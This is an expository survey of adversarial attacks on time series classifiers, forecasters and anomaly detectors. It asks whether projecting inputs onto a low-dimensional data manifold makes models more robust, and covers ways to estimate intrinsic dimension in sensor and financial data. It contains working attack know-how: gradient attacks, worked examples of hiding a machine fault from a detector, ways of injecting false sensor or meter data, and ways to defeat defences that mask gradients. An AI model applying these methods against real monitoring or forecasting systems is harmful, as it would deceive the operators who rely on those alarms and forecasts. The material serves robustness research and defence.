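# Adversarial robustness of time series models: does projecting data onto its intrinsic features resist attack?

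## Time series models, adversarial attacks and the data manifold

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as wrist acceleration, the voltage across a chest, the load on a power line or a share price. Machine learning models label these series, predict how they will continue, or flag stretches that look abnormal. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its input.

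Deep networks for time series are often vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, attacked a residual network, a standard deep classifier, on all 85 datasets then in the public UCR benchmark archive. A single-step attack cut its accuracy by 43.2% on average, and one that took many small steps cut it by 56.89%. In one case, the network correctly labelled the spectrum of a coffee sample as Robusta, but labelled it as the more valuable Arabica after a small change to the curve.

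One explanation for such failures is that an attacker can push a series in directions along which real data never vary. Real series obey physical and statistical constraints, so they occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs. If this explanation is correct, a model that receives only the few features along which real data vary should be harder to attack.

### How a series becomes a model's input

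The sampling rate is the number of readings a sensor takes per second. Each measured quantity is a channel, and a window is the series of consecutive time steps that the model receives as one example. If an accelerometer measures three axes 50 times a second, a two-second window has 100 time steps in each of three channels, so the input dimension, d, is 300. Doubling the sampling rate doubles d, even though the motion being measured is the same.

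Forecasting models cut a series slightly differently. In the usual scheme, described in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026), the model receives the last L time steps of all variables (the lookback window) and predicts the next H (the horizon). The window slides forward one step at a time, so a series of length T yields T − L − H + 1 pairs of input and target. Neighbouring windows share all but one time step, and a single reading can appear in as many as L inputs. An attack that treats each window separately will usually assign several different false values to the same reading, but a stored record can hold only one. Su and colleagues therefore built attacks that change each time step in the same way in every window where it appears.

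A classifier returns a probability for each label. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) uses as an illustration a benchmark task in which the classifier decides from the horizontal position of a person's hand whether the hand holds a gun. A forecaster returns future values, sometimes with a probability distribution around them. An anomaly detector returns a score that rises as a window departs from normal data, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. An error can therefore be a wrong label, a forecast far from the truth, or a missed or false alarm. An attacker can also choose the direction of a forecast error. *INTARG* (2026) reviews earlier work that includes attacks aimed specifically at over-estimation or under-estimation.

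### Budgets and norms

An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ, where x is a clean input and δ is a small change that somebody chose in order to make the model fail. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, and two measures of size dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length. If an engineer rescales each channel to a standard deviation of one, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every reading by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. For the 300-number window, this allows an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √300, or about 1.73. For a 30-number input, it allows only 0.55. The same ℓ∞ budget ε therefore allows attacks of different ℓ2 length when two models take inputs of different length, a problem that comes up constantly in comparisons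 between raw and reduced data.

*It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), describes two ways to report robustness. Researchers either fix the budget and count errors, or look for the smallest change that produces an error. Counting errors at a fixed budget gives the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly handled inputs that the attack turns into errors, and robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that no permitted change can turn into an error. Nobody can search every permitted change, and a stronger attack might find errors that a weaker one missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes explicit.

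### Three gradient-based attacks

Almost all standard adversarial attacks come from image recognition. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) reports that research on time series is comparatively limited, and research on forecasting even more so. The methods carry over because they need only a differentiable model and a loss L(x, y), which measures how wrong the model's output for x is when the truth is y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one slope for each of the input's d numbers, and the attacker uses each slope to choose which way to move that number.

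**The fast gradient sign method.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest version. Compute the gradient once, keep only the sign of each entry, and move every number by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A five-point series shows the arithmetic. Suppose a vibration sensor records short bumps, and a linear classifier computes the score w·x − 0.6, with a positive score meaning "fault". The true label is "fault", so the loss rises as the score falls, and the attacker moves each reading against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1:

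| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean series x | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight w | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Change δ | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Attacked series x′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The clean score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is classified as a fault. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the fault is no longer detected. Any ε above 0.2/6, about 0.033, would have been enough to hide it. Random noise of the same size would raise the score as often as lower it.

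For a linear classifier, this single step is the worst possible change within the ℓ∞ budget. The sum of absolute weights grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. On images of handwritten 3s and 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues found that ε = 0.25 raised the error of a logistic regression from 1.6% to 99%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in time series. Networks trained on short series were harder to fool, and the dataset with the shortest series, 24 points, was the second hardest to attack.

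**Projected gradient descent.** In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, and one long step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterated form of the attack standard. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, takes a small step of size α along its sign, and clips any number that has strayed more than ε from its clean value. Then the attacker repeats:

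xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for the clipping, which projects onto the set of permitted changes. This is a different operation from projecting data onto their intrinsic features. Without the random start, the procedure is the basic iterative method, the many-step attack in the UCR experiment above.

Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from image networks with informative gradients, so it does not cover defences that make gradients uninformative.

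**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** The two methods above spend a given budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),  with f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score for class i before the network converts scores into probabilities. With κ = 0, the term f is positive while another class scores higher than t, and zero once t's score equals or exceeds all the others. A larger κ requires the network to misclassify the input with more confidence. If the constant c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search reaches a wrong label with a larger change to the input than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good c by binary search, and in their comparison of objectives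 they run up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. They write x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) and optimise over v, which keeps every x′ᵢ in the valid range from 0 to 1. For a sensor, the valid range is the range of values the device can report.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks use a network's raw scores because probability-based losses can be almost flat around a confidently classified input, leaving too little gradient for an attack to follow. Defensive distillation, a training method that smooths a network's outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on distilled networks 100% of the time.

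Su and colleagues note that early work on attacking forecasting models replaced the classification loss with the mean squared error of the forecast. The Carlini-Wagner objective needs more changes, because a forecaster has no class scores and someone must first decide how large an error counts as success.

### What the attacker knows, and where the change enters

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most submit inputs and read outputs.

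Black-box attackers cannot access a model's gradient, so they often train a copy of the model and attack the copy first. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, trained a "student" network to imitate a target classifier, trained a second network to fool the student, and used the resulting series against the target. One target was a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares series after stretching them into alignment. This classifier has no gradient, but the attack still caused errors on all 42 UCR datasets they tried.

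An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defended system. Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from how much the attacker knows. If a defender puts a projection step in front of a classifier, an attacker who knows every parameter of the classifier but ignores the projection when computing the gradient is running a white-box attack that is not adaptive. Claims of robustness based on such attacks have often failed under adaptive ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from one leading conference, found that seven depended on unusable gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more defences, whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively.

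The attacker also has to get the change into the data somewhere, and time series systems offer several places:

- At the sensor, the attacker alters the physical signal before the device digitises it. *Sensor Security* (2022) lists attacks that disturb accelerometers and gyroscopes with sound or ultrasound at their resonant frequency, and *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) cites remote signals that induce false waveforms in pacemakers and temperature sensors. Such an attacker rarely has free control of every sample.
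- In the data feed, the attacker edits numbers in transit or storage. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) assumes an intruder with write access to a limited set of sensors through the wiring, a gateway or the software interface that collects readings. The false pedestrian counts must still be whole numbers that the device could report. In electricity markets, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes how false meter readings bias forecasts and lead to wrong trading decisions.
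- At the computed features, the attacker changes the averages, spectra or principal components that the model takes as input.

Most experiments let the attacker set each model input freely, an assumption that Carlini and colleagues note often goes unstated. The assumption is decisive for a defence based on projection, because changes made at the sensor or in the feed must pass through the projection, while changes made directly to the features bypass it. A budget of 0.1 in raw readings is also not equivalent to one of 0.1 in projected features, because the projection rescales and mixes the readings.

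### The data manifold

Two thermometers on the same metal plate always rise and fall together, so plotting one reading against the other gives points along a line in a plane. Each example has two numbers, but one number, the position along the line, determines both. Warming the plate moves the point along the line. Raising one reading by half a degree and lowering the other by the same amount moves the point off the line, into a region that has no real data and where training has not constrained the model's output.

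The line is a simple data manifold. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, that looks flat from close up. The manifold hypothesis holds that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) says this structure typically results from the constraints of physical laws. The intrinsic dimension m is the number of values needed to locate a point on the manifold. *GradID* (2025) describes it as the minimal number of parameters needed to describe the data "without significant information loss". The codimension, d − m, is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. The thermometers have d = 2, m = 1 and codimension 1. For real data, researchers have to estimate m from samples.

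An on-manifold perturbation keeps the input on the data manifold, while an off-manifold perturbation moves it away. Stutz and colleagues introduced this distinction for adversarial examples in 2019, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already connected the manifold with attacks in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). They observed that a classifier which resists every change of size up to ε must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has the full dimension d even when the manifold is only a curve, so training data on the curve provide little information about most of the tube. Salvatore and colleagues put natural images of one class at about 20 dimensions in an input space of 3,072. They also describe adversarial examples as unsolved after more than a decade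 of work.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to look for the low-dimensional part. It subtracts the average μ of the data and finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping k directions as the columns of a matrix U gives

z = Uᵀ(x − μ)  and  x̂ = μ + Uz

where z is the short list of k features and x̂ is the series that PCA rebuilds from them. An attacker's change δ reaches the features only as Uᵀδ, and whatever part of δ lies at right angles to the k directions vanishes. The features z are one kind of intrinsic-feature representation, a version of the input that keeps only the estimated intrinsic features. Selecting a few channels or training an encoder network produces other kinds.

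PCA fits a flat surface to the data, but time series often lie on curved ones. For example, a 300-number window of a pure tone with fixed pitch and loudness is determined by one number, the point in the cycle where it starts, so m = 1. But the set of all such windows forms a closed loop, which PCA needs two directions to represent. If the pitch also varies, m rises to 2, while the surface bends through many more directions. PCA with too few components discards real variation, but keeping enough components to capture that variation readmits directions that lead off the manifold. PCA also ranks directions by variance, which may not match their usefulness for the task.

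### Does a smaller representation force a larger attack?

A gradient-based attack may need to change the original series more to cause an error when the model receives only intrinsic features. This is true of the vibration sensor if every clean recording is the shape (1, 2, 3, 2, 1) multiplied by some height. The clean series then form a line in five-dimensional space, with m = 1 and codimension 4, and the example above has height 0.2. On this line, the classifier reports a fault whenever the height exceeds 0.15. The attacked series (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) has a flat top that no clean recording has. Projecting it back onto the line gives a height of 0.195, so the classifier reports the fault again.

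That attack was not adaptive, however. An attacker who accounts for the projection lowers all five readings together, and the fault goes undetected once ε exceeds 0.106. The projection roughly triples the necessary budget from 0.033, but does not prevent the attack.

Three different things can lie behind a report that projection "improves robustness", and the same example separates them.

The projection here removes four of the five directions an attack could use, but that alone does not guarantee more robustness. If the original weights had already been proportional to the bump shape, those four directions would not have affected the classifier's output, and the necessary budget would have been 0.106 with or without the projection.

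The distance to error rises from 0.033 to 0.106, which is what a defender wants. The increase has to hold in the coordinates where the attacker acts and against an adaptive attack. It is also limited, because projection does not remove errors that lie on the manifold. On images, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones, although the experiments used approximations because true on-manifold examples are hard to construct.

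Some defences only make the gradient harder to compute. If each reading is rounded to two decimals before it reaches the original five-weight classifier, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the fast gradient sign method returns the clean series unchanged. But a change of just over 0.035 per reading still makes the classifier miss the fault, and that is hardly more than it took without rounding. Athalye and colleagues get around such steps by running the model as it is but computing the gradient as if rounding left the readings unchanged. They also list signs that a defence has this weakness: a one-step attack beats an iterated one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or attacks succeed less than 100% of the time even with no limit on how much they can change the input.

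## How intrinsic dimension is measured in sensor and financial series

Whether sequential data lie near a low-dimensional surface depends on what produces them. A swinging pendulum's angle and speed at the start of a window determine every reading in it, so two numbers describe the window however long it is. A share's return today is almost no help in predicting its return tomorrow, so describing a window of 100 daily returns takes close to 100 numbers. Most real series fall between these cases, and researchers have to estimate their dimension from short, noisy records.

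### Windows of a deterministic signal

Engineers often have a single sensor on a machine whose state has several dimensions. Delay embedding uses past readings in place of the missing sensors, treating a window of d successive readings as the coordinates of one point in d-dimensional space. As the window slides forward, the point traces a path. If the sensor samples very densely, practitioners use readings separated by a fixed delay instead of successive ones.

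A sine wave shows how this works. Suppose the wave advances by 45° between readings. A single reading of 0.71 is ambiguous, because the wave passes that height once on the way up and once on the way down. Two readings settle it: 0.71 followed by 1 means rising, and 0.71 followed by 0 means falling. If α is the angle between readings, every pair satisfies

xₜ² + xₜ₊₁² − 2·xₜ·xₜ₊₁·cos α = sin² α

This is the equation of an ellipse, and each point on it corresponds to exactly one moment in the cycle. Longer windows also trace a closed loop, as in the earlier pure-tone example, so m stays at 1 no matter how many readings a window holds.

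Takens' theorem, from 1981, extends this to other deterministic systems. The set of states that a system settles into is its attractor. Topel (2026), in *Phase spaces of phase spaces*, states the theorem for states that move on a compact smooth surface of dimension m. Let φ be the rule that takes each state to the next, and h the measurement that turns a state into a reading. The window that starts at state x is

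F(x) = ( h(x), h(φ(x)), h(φ²(x)), …, h(φᵈ⁻¹(x)) )

If d ≥ 2m + 1, then for generic φ and h the windows form a smooth copy of the original surface, with one window for each state. The condition on d rules out crossings, because two pieces of an m-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space typically meet in a set of dimension 2m − d, and typically do not meet at all once d exceeds 2m. For the sine wave, the theorem guarantees such a copy with three readings per window, although two are enough. The word "generic" allows for exceptions. For example, sampling the sine exactly once per cycle gives the same reading every time, so the loop collapses to a point.

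Chaotic systems often have fractal attractors, whose dimension need not be a whole number. For these, a later version of the theorem requires d to exceed twice the box-counting dimension. According to *Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025), the box-counting dimension equals the ordinary intrinsic dimension when the attractor is a manifold.

Takens' theorem assumes a deterministic, stationary system and noise-free measurements. *Selecting embedding delays* (2023) adds that it requires unlimited data of unlimited precision. No sensor record meets these conditions. Topel cites extensions that tolerate bounded random forcing, but a person wearing an accelerometer can decide to stop or turn at any moment, and the earlier readings don't determine that decision. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect low dimension in data from a vibrating bearing, but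 a much weaker reason to expect it in human activity data.

Since m is also unknown in advance, the window length has to be estimated from the data. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) lists several techniques for this, including false nearest neighbours. In this method, the analyst lengthens the window by one reading and counts how many close pairs of windows suddenly separate. Those pairs were close only because the shorter window mapped different states to nearby points. The window is long enough when hardly any pairs separate.

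### Estimating the dimension from samples

PCA gives the simplest estimate. List the variances of the windows along the principal components, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The estimate is the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.95

or whatever other threshold the analyst prefers. The method works well for linear manifolds, according to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), but on curved ones k counts the flat directions needed to contain the surface.

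Other estimators count the data points within a radius r of a given point. Doubling r doubles the count if the data lie on a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a sheet. In general the count grows as rᵐ, so the growth rate gives m without any assumption that the surface is flat. The correlation sum C(ε) applies this to a whole dataset by measuring the share of all pairs of points that are closer together than ε. The estimate of m is the slope of log C(ε) against log ε where the plot is straight.

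The two-nearest-neighbour estimator needs only two distances per point. For each point, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and take the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the data are spread evenly nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that the ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵐ. Writing F(μ) for the share of points with a ratio of at most μ gives

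m = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

The analyst sorts the ratios, computes F from their ranks, and fits a straight line through the origin to −log(1 − F) against log μ. The slope of this line is m. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a shortcut. Half the ratios lie below the median, so F = 1/2 there and m = log 2 / log μ, where μ is the median ratio. A median of 1.41 means two dimensions, and a median of 1.07 means about ten. At higher dimensions the estimate therefore depends on very small differences between distances.

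Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes the growth rate around one point, and Amsaleg and colleagues have tied it to vulnerability, as Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) recount in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it by maximum likelihood from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

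LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Here is the calculation for a window with five neighbours.

| Neighbour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rᵢ | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| log(rᵢ / r₅) | −0.80 | −0.46 | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0 |

The logarithms add up to −1.64, their average is −0.328, and the estimate is 1/0.328, or about 3.05. This is too high, because the distances are those expected on a flat two-dimensional sheet, where the i-th of five neighbours sits at √(i/5) of the largest distance. The error comes from using so few neighbours, and with 50 arranged in the same way, the formula gives 2.12. But using more neighbours includes points further away, and eventually the neighbourhood is no longer local. The two nearest distances here have a ratio of 1.4. If that were the median ratio over the whole dataset, the shortcut would give log 2 / log 1.4 = 2.06.

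Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, use the same name for something else. They take a network with D adjustable parameters, fix a random starting point θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and k columns, and train only the k numbers in v, where

θ = θ₀ + Pv

They raise k until the network reaches 90% of the performance it has when all D parameters are free, and call that k the intrinsic dimension. It describes a dataset, its labels and a network together. On images of handwritten digits, they found 750 for a fully connected network and 290 for a convolutional one. They then shuffled the pixels in the same way in every image. This leaves the distances between images unchanged, so PCA and neighbour counts would give the same answers as before, but the figure for the convolutional network rose to 1,400. Subtracting this k from d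 therefore does not give a codimension.

### Estimates from sensor data

The clearest low-dimensional results come from laboratory systems. In *Estimating fractal dimensions*, Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2021) first tested the correlation sum on a simulated chaotic signal whose attractor has dimension 3. The estimates levelled off near 3 once the window length d reached 4. This levelling-off is the usual evidence that a series has a low-dimensional source. They then found a dimension of about 3 in measurements from an electrochemical oscillator. Records of different lengths gave similar values, with less uncertainty for longer records.

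Datseris and colleagues chose experiments that other work already described as clean, low-dimensional chaos, so their result is little evidence of how common such sensor data are. Even within this selection, the slope they report for heartbeat-interval recordings is the slope of the noise. They included temperatures reconstructed from the Vostok ice core as a hard case. The estimates for these temperatures never settled as the window grew, and the correlation sum and an entropy-based estimator disagreed widely.

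Many sensors observing one process produce a different kind of redundancy. *TRAKNN* (2026) searches for rare weather trajectories in 75 years of daily sea-level pressure on a grid of about 50,000 points. Nearby points have nearly the same pressure, and PCA reduces each daily map to 33 numbers. Of the 100 rarest dates found in the full data, 99 were also among the 100 rarest found in the reduced data, so the discarded directions hardly mattered for that task. This result depends on redundancy across channels and does not carry over to a long window from one channel.

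Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the intrinsic dimension of electrical brain activity in *Complexity and Stability of Neural Activity Across Aging and Neurodegenerative Disease*. They cut each electrode's signal into one-second windows of 100 values and applied the maximum-likelihood estimator with 50 neighbours. Dimension rose with age among 365 healthy people. It was lower in 129 people with mild cognitive impairment and 109 with Alzheimer's disease than in 136 healthy controls. The order of the groups was the same with 10 and with 100 neighbours. A model trained on one population may therefore receive data with a different intrinsic dimension when it is used on another.

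### Common factors and single assets in finance

Financial data can have few intrinsic dimensions or almost as many as it has variables, depending on which variables are included. A yield curve lists the interest rates for loans of different lengths on one date. *A Three-Factor Hull-White Scenario Generator for Macro-Financial Stress Forecasting* (2026) applies PCA to US dollar yields at five maturities, from one year to thirty, between 2010 and 2024. The first component moves all the rates together and explains 78.03% of the variation. The second tilts the curve and explains 21.17%, and the third bends it and explains 0.72%, for a total of 99.92%. The first two together pass a 95% threshold, so the estimate at that threshold is two dimensions out of five.

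Economists have long read such figures as evidence that three factors drive interest rates. In *Deconstructing the Yield Curve*, Crump and Gospodinov (2019) argue that the figures can arise from arithmetic alone. The log price of a bond that matures in n periods is minus the sum of n forward rates, which are today's rates for each single future period. A 40-period bond and a 39-period bond share 39 of these rates, so their prices move together whatever the rates do. Crump and Gospodinov computed the principal components of bond prices built from 40 independent forward rates, so the true number of drivers was 40. Three components still explained more than 93% of the variation, with the familiar level, slope and curvature shapes. They acknowledge that the assumption of independent rates is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of the summing. Their later paper, *On the Factor Structure of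 Bond Returns* (2022), concludes that the standard evidence tends to favour a much lower dimension than the true one, and gives numerical examples in which relying on that evidence is costly.

Bond prices in this example vary little outside three directions, so the data cloud is thin in the other directions, and the geometric account of attacks depends on this thinness. But a defender who keeps only those three components discards most of what distinguishes 40 independent drivers, and a forecaster may need some of that information.

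The same arithmetic applies to share prices. A log price, measured from the start of the window, is a running sum of returns. If the returns are independent and have equal variance, 40 successive log prices have the same covariances as the 40 bond prices, and three components again explain more than 93% of the variation. The 40 returns contain the same information as the log prices, but each of their components explains only one fortieth of the variation, so a 95% threshold requires 38 components.

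Real returns come close to this picture. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the correlation between one return and the next is about zero, but the absolute sizes of returns stay correlated for a long time because calm and turbulent periods cluster. Returns are therefore not independent, although the clustering mostly makes returns larger in some windows than in others and does little to confine the windows to particular directions. *Chaos in Fractionally Integrated Generalized Autoregressive Conditional Heteroskedastic Processes* (2016) simulated series with this kind of long-lasting clustering and computed the correlation dimension for windows of 1 to 20 values. With the delay between values set by mutual information, a standard criterion, the estimates did not converge for any of the simulated models. A search over delays of 1 to 20 steps identified only the delays at which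 the estimates came closest to levelling off.

An input that covers many shares on the same day has more structure. The difficulty is that chance alone produces some large eigenvalues in a correlation matrix estimated from limited data. For N unrelated return series observed on q days, with q larger than N, *Analysis of the Principal Components of Correlation Matrices* (2026) gives the range in which noise eigenvalues should fall, known as the Marčenko-Pastur band:

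λ± = (1 ± √(N/q))²

With 500 shares and 2,000 days of data, the correlation matrix of uncorrelated returns would have eigenvalues between about 0.25 and 2.25. Analysts treat each eigenvalue above this range as a common factor. In 13 years of data, *Recovering Structural Organization in Noisy Correlation Networks* (2026) finds 16 such eigenvalues for the S&P 500, 12 for India's NIFTY 500 and 10 for the NIFTY 200. Topel describes the largest factor in the S&P 500 as the market itself, with nearly equal weight on every share, followed by a few factors that correspond to industries.

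Daily returns on many shares vary most along a few directions but also vary substantially along all the others, so finding sixteen factors does not mean that the returns lie on a 16-dimensional manifold. In pure noise the eigenvalues average 1, which is the full variance of one standardised share, so even directions inside the noise band carry substantial variance. An attacker who moves one share's return independently of the market may therefore produce a change that also occurs in real data.

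Estimates for whole economies are lower relative to the amount of data. Topel combined 281,536 macroeconomic and financial series, embedded each one with delays, compared the resulting shapes, and estimated an effective dimension of 7.3 ± 0.2. He notes that conventional linear factor models of the US economy usually have four to eight factors. His estimate describes how the series relate to one another, not the dimension of the windows a forecaster would use.

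### Where the estimates go wrong

Measurement noise moves each reading independently, so at small distances the data fill all d dimensions, which inflates every estimate based on those distances. Datseris and colleagues took a chaotic system with three coordinates and an attractor of dimension 1.9, and added noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the signal's. The correlation sum then had a slope of about 3, the dimension of the noise, over most of the range of distances. The slope fell back towards the true value only at the largest distances. An analyst can look for this second slope and check that it stays constant as the window grows, since the noise slope keeps rising.

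The two-nearest-neighbour estimator uses only the distances from each point to its two closest neighbours, so it cannot draw on larger distances. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that the estimator's results increase with the number of data points, and uses a quarter of the sample to limit the effect. *Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection* (2026) calls the extra dimensions in such estimates "shadow dimensions" and attributes them to the maximum-likelihood estimator as well.

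Estimates can also look reliable but be too low. Datseris and colleagues tested an estimator from extreme value theory on the Nifty 50, an Indian share index that they considered unlikely to be deterministic. The correlation sum and the entropy method did not converge. The extreme-value estimator stayed at about 2.5 for every window length from five upwards and passed three other checks of its validity. With its simplest fit, that estimator has the same formula as the maximum-likelihood estimate worked out by hand above. A small, stable number from either is therefore poor evidence that a price series has a low-dimensional source.

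Overlapping windows cause a different error. When a window slides one step at a time over a smooth signal, its closest neighbours are usually the windows just before and just after it. They are close because hardly any time has passed, not because the system has returned to the same state. The correlation sum then partly measures the path itself, which is one-dimensional, so the dimension estimate is too low. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator can instead give a very large estimate, because the previous and next windows lie at almost equal distances and the ratio μ is close to 1. The standard remedy, the Theiler window, excludes pairs of windows that lie within a set number of time steps of each other. Yu and colleagues avoided shared readings by cutting their recordings into non-overlapping windows, although adjacent windows can still resemble each other.

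Both the theorem and the estimators assume one unchanging attractor. Datseris and colleagues simulated a system while steadily raising a parameter that took it from periodic motion to chaos of dimension about 5. The correlation sum still produced a clean straight line, but its slope fell between the dimensions of the periodic and chaotic motion and described no stage of the run. To detect such changes, they suggest dividing the record both into consecutive blocks and into interleaved samples (for example, every tenth point, from different starting points), then estimating the dimension of each part. If the system has changed, the estimates will differ across the consecutive blocks but agree across the interleaved samples.

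*Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection* reports that the estimated dimension of features built from two US share-index funds shifts when investors start to herd. Dimension can also differ between groups at the same time. *Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension* (2019) used 31 balance-sheet variables to separate about 8,000 firms into four manifolds of dimension 5.4, 6.4, 7.0 and 9.1. The data were a cross-section of companies, not a set of time windows. Firms with low credit ratings tended to be on the low-dimensional manifolds, a pattern that a single average dimension would have hidden.

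PCA overestimates the dimension of curved surfaces. The pure tone of varying pitch has m = 2, but if its pitch can be anywhere between 1 and 5 hertz, two-second windows span roughly 16 linear directions (twice the bandwidth in hertz times the window length in seconds). PCA with a high threshold therefore gives about 16, while a neighbour count on clean data would give 2.

Finally, estimating a high dimension takes a great deal of data. Datseris and colleagues cite a limit from Eckmann and Ruelle, under which N points cannot give an estimate above 2·log₁₀ N if the correlation sum becomes straight at a tenth of the data's diameter. The limit is 5.4 for 500 points, 8 for 10,000 and 10 for 100,000. By this rule, confirming the published estimate of 9 to 11 for the MHealth body-sensor recordings with the correlation sum would take between about 30,000 and 300,000 points. The five-minute resting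 recordings in one of the brain-activity datasets yield only 300 windows per electrode, so comparisons between groups are safer there than the absolute values. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) points out that even an accurate estimate of dimension is not enough to show that the data lie on a smooth manifold.

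## Why directions off the manifold should help an attacker

A direction in which clean data never vary helps an attacker only if the model's output changes along it. For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how much an attacker gains from such directions and how much of that gain projection removes.

### Splitting a linear classifier's weights

Subtract the average from every window, and suppose that the clean windows then lie on a flat m-dimensional surface through the origin. The classifier computes the score s(x) = w·x + b and chooses a label by its sign. The weight vector splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it:

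w = w_on + w_off

For every clean window w_off·x = 0, so w_off has no effect on clean scores. An attacker's change δ shifts the score by w_on·δ + w_off·δ, and the most efficient ℓ2 change points along w. The shortest change that reaches the decision boundary has length

|s(x)| / ‖w‖₂,  with  ‖w‖₂² = ‖w_on‖₂² + ‖w_off‖₂²

Projecting each window onto the surface before it reaches the same classifier leaves clean scores unchanged, because clean windows already lie on the surface. The attacker can then affect the score only through w_on, so the distance to an error rises to |s(x)| / ‖w_on‖₂.

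Suppose a window has a score of 1 and the classifier has ‖w_on‖ = 1. If ‖w_off‖ = 2, the window's distance from the decision boundary is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If ‖w_off‖ = 0.3, the distance is already about 0.96. Projection raises it to 1 in both cases, but an attacker with a budget slightly above 1 still succeeds by moving the window along the surface.

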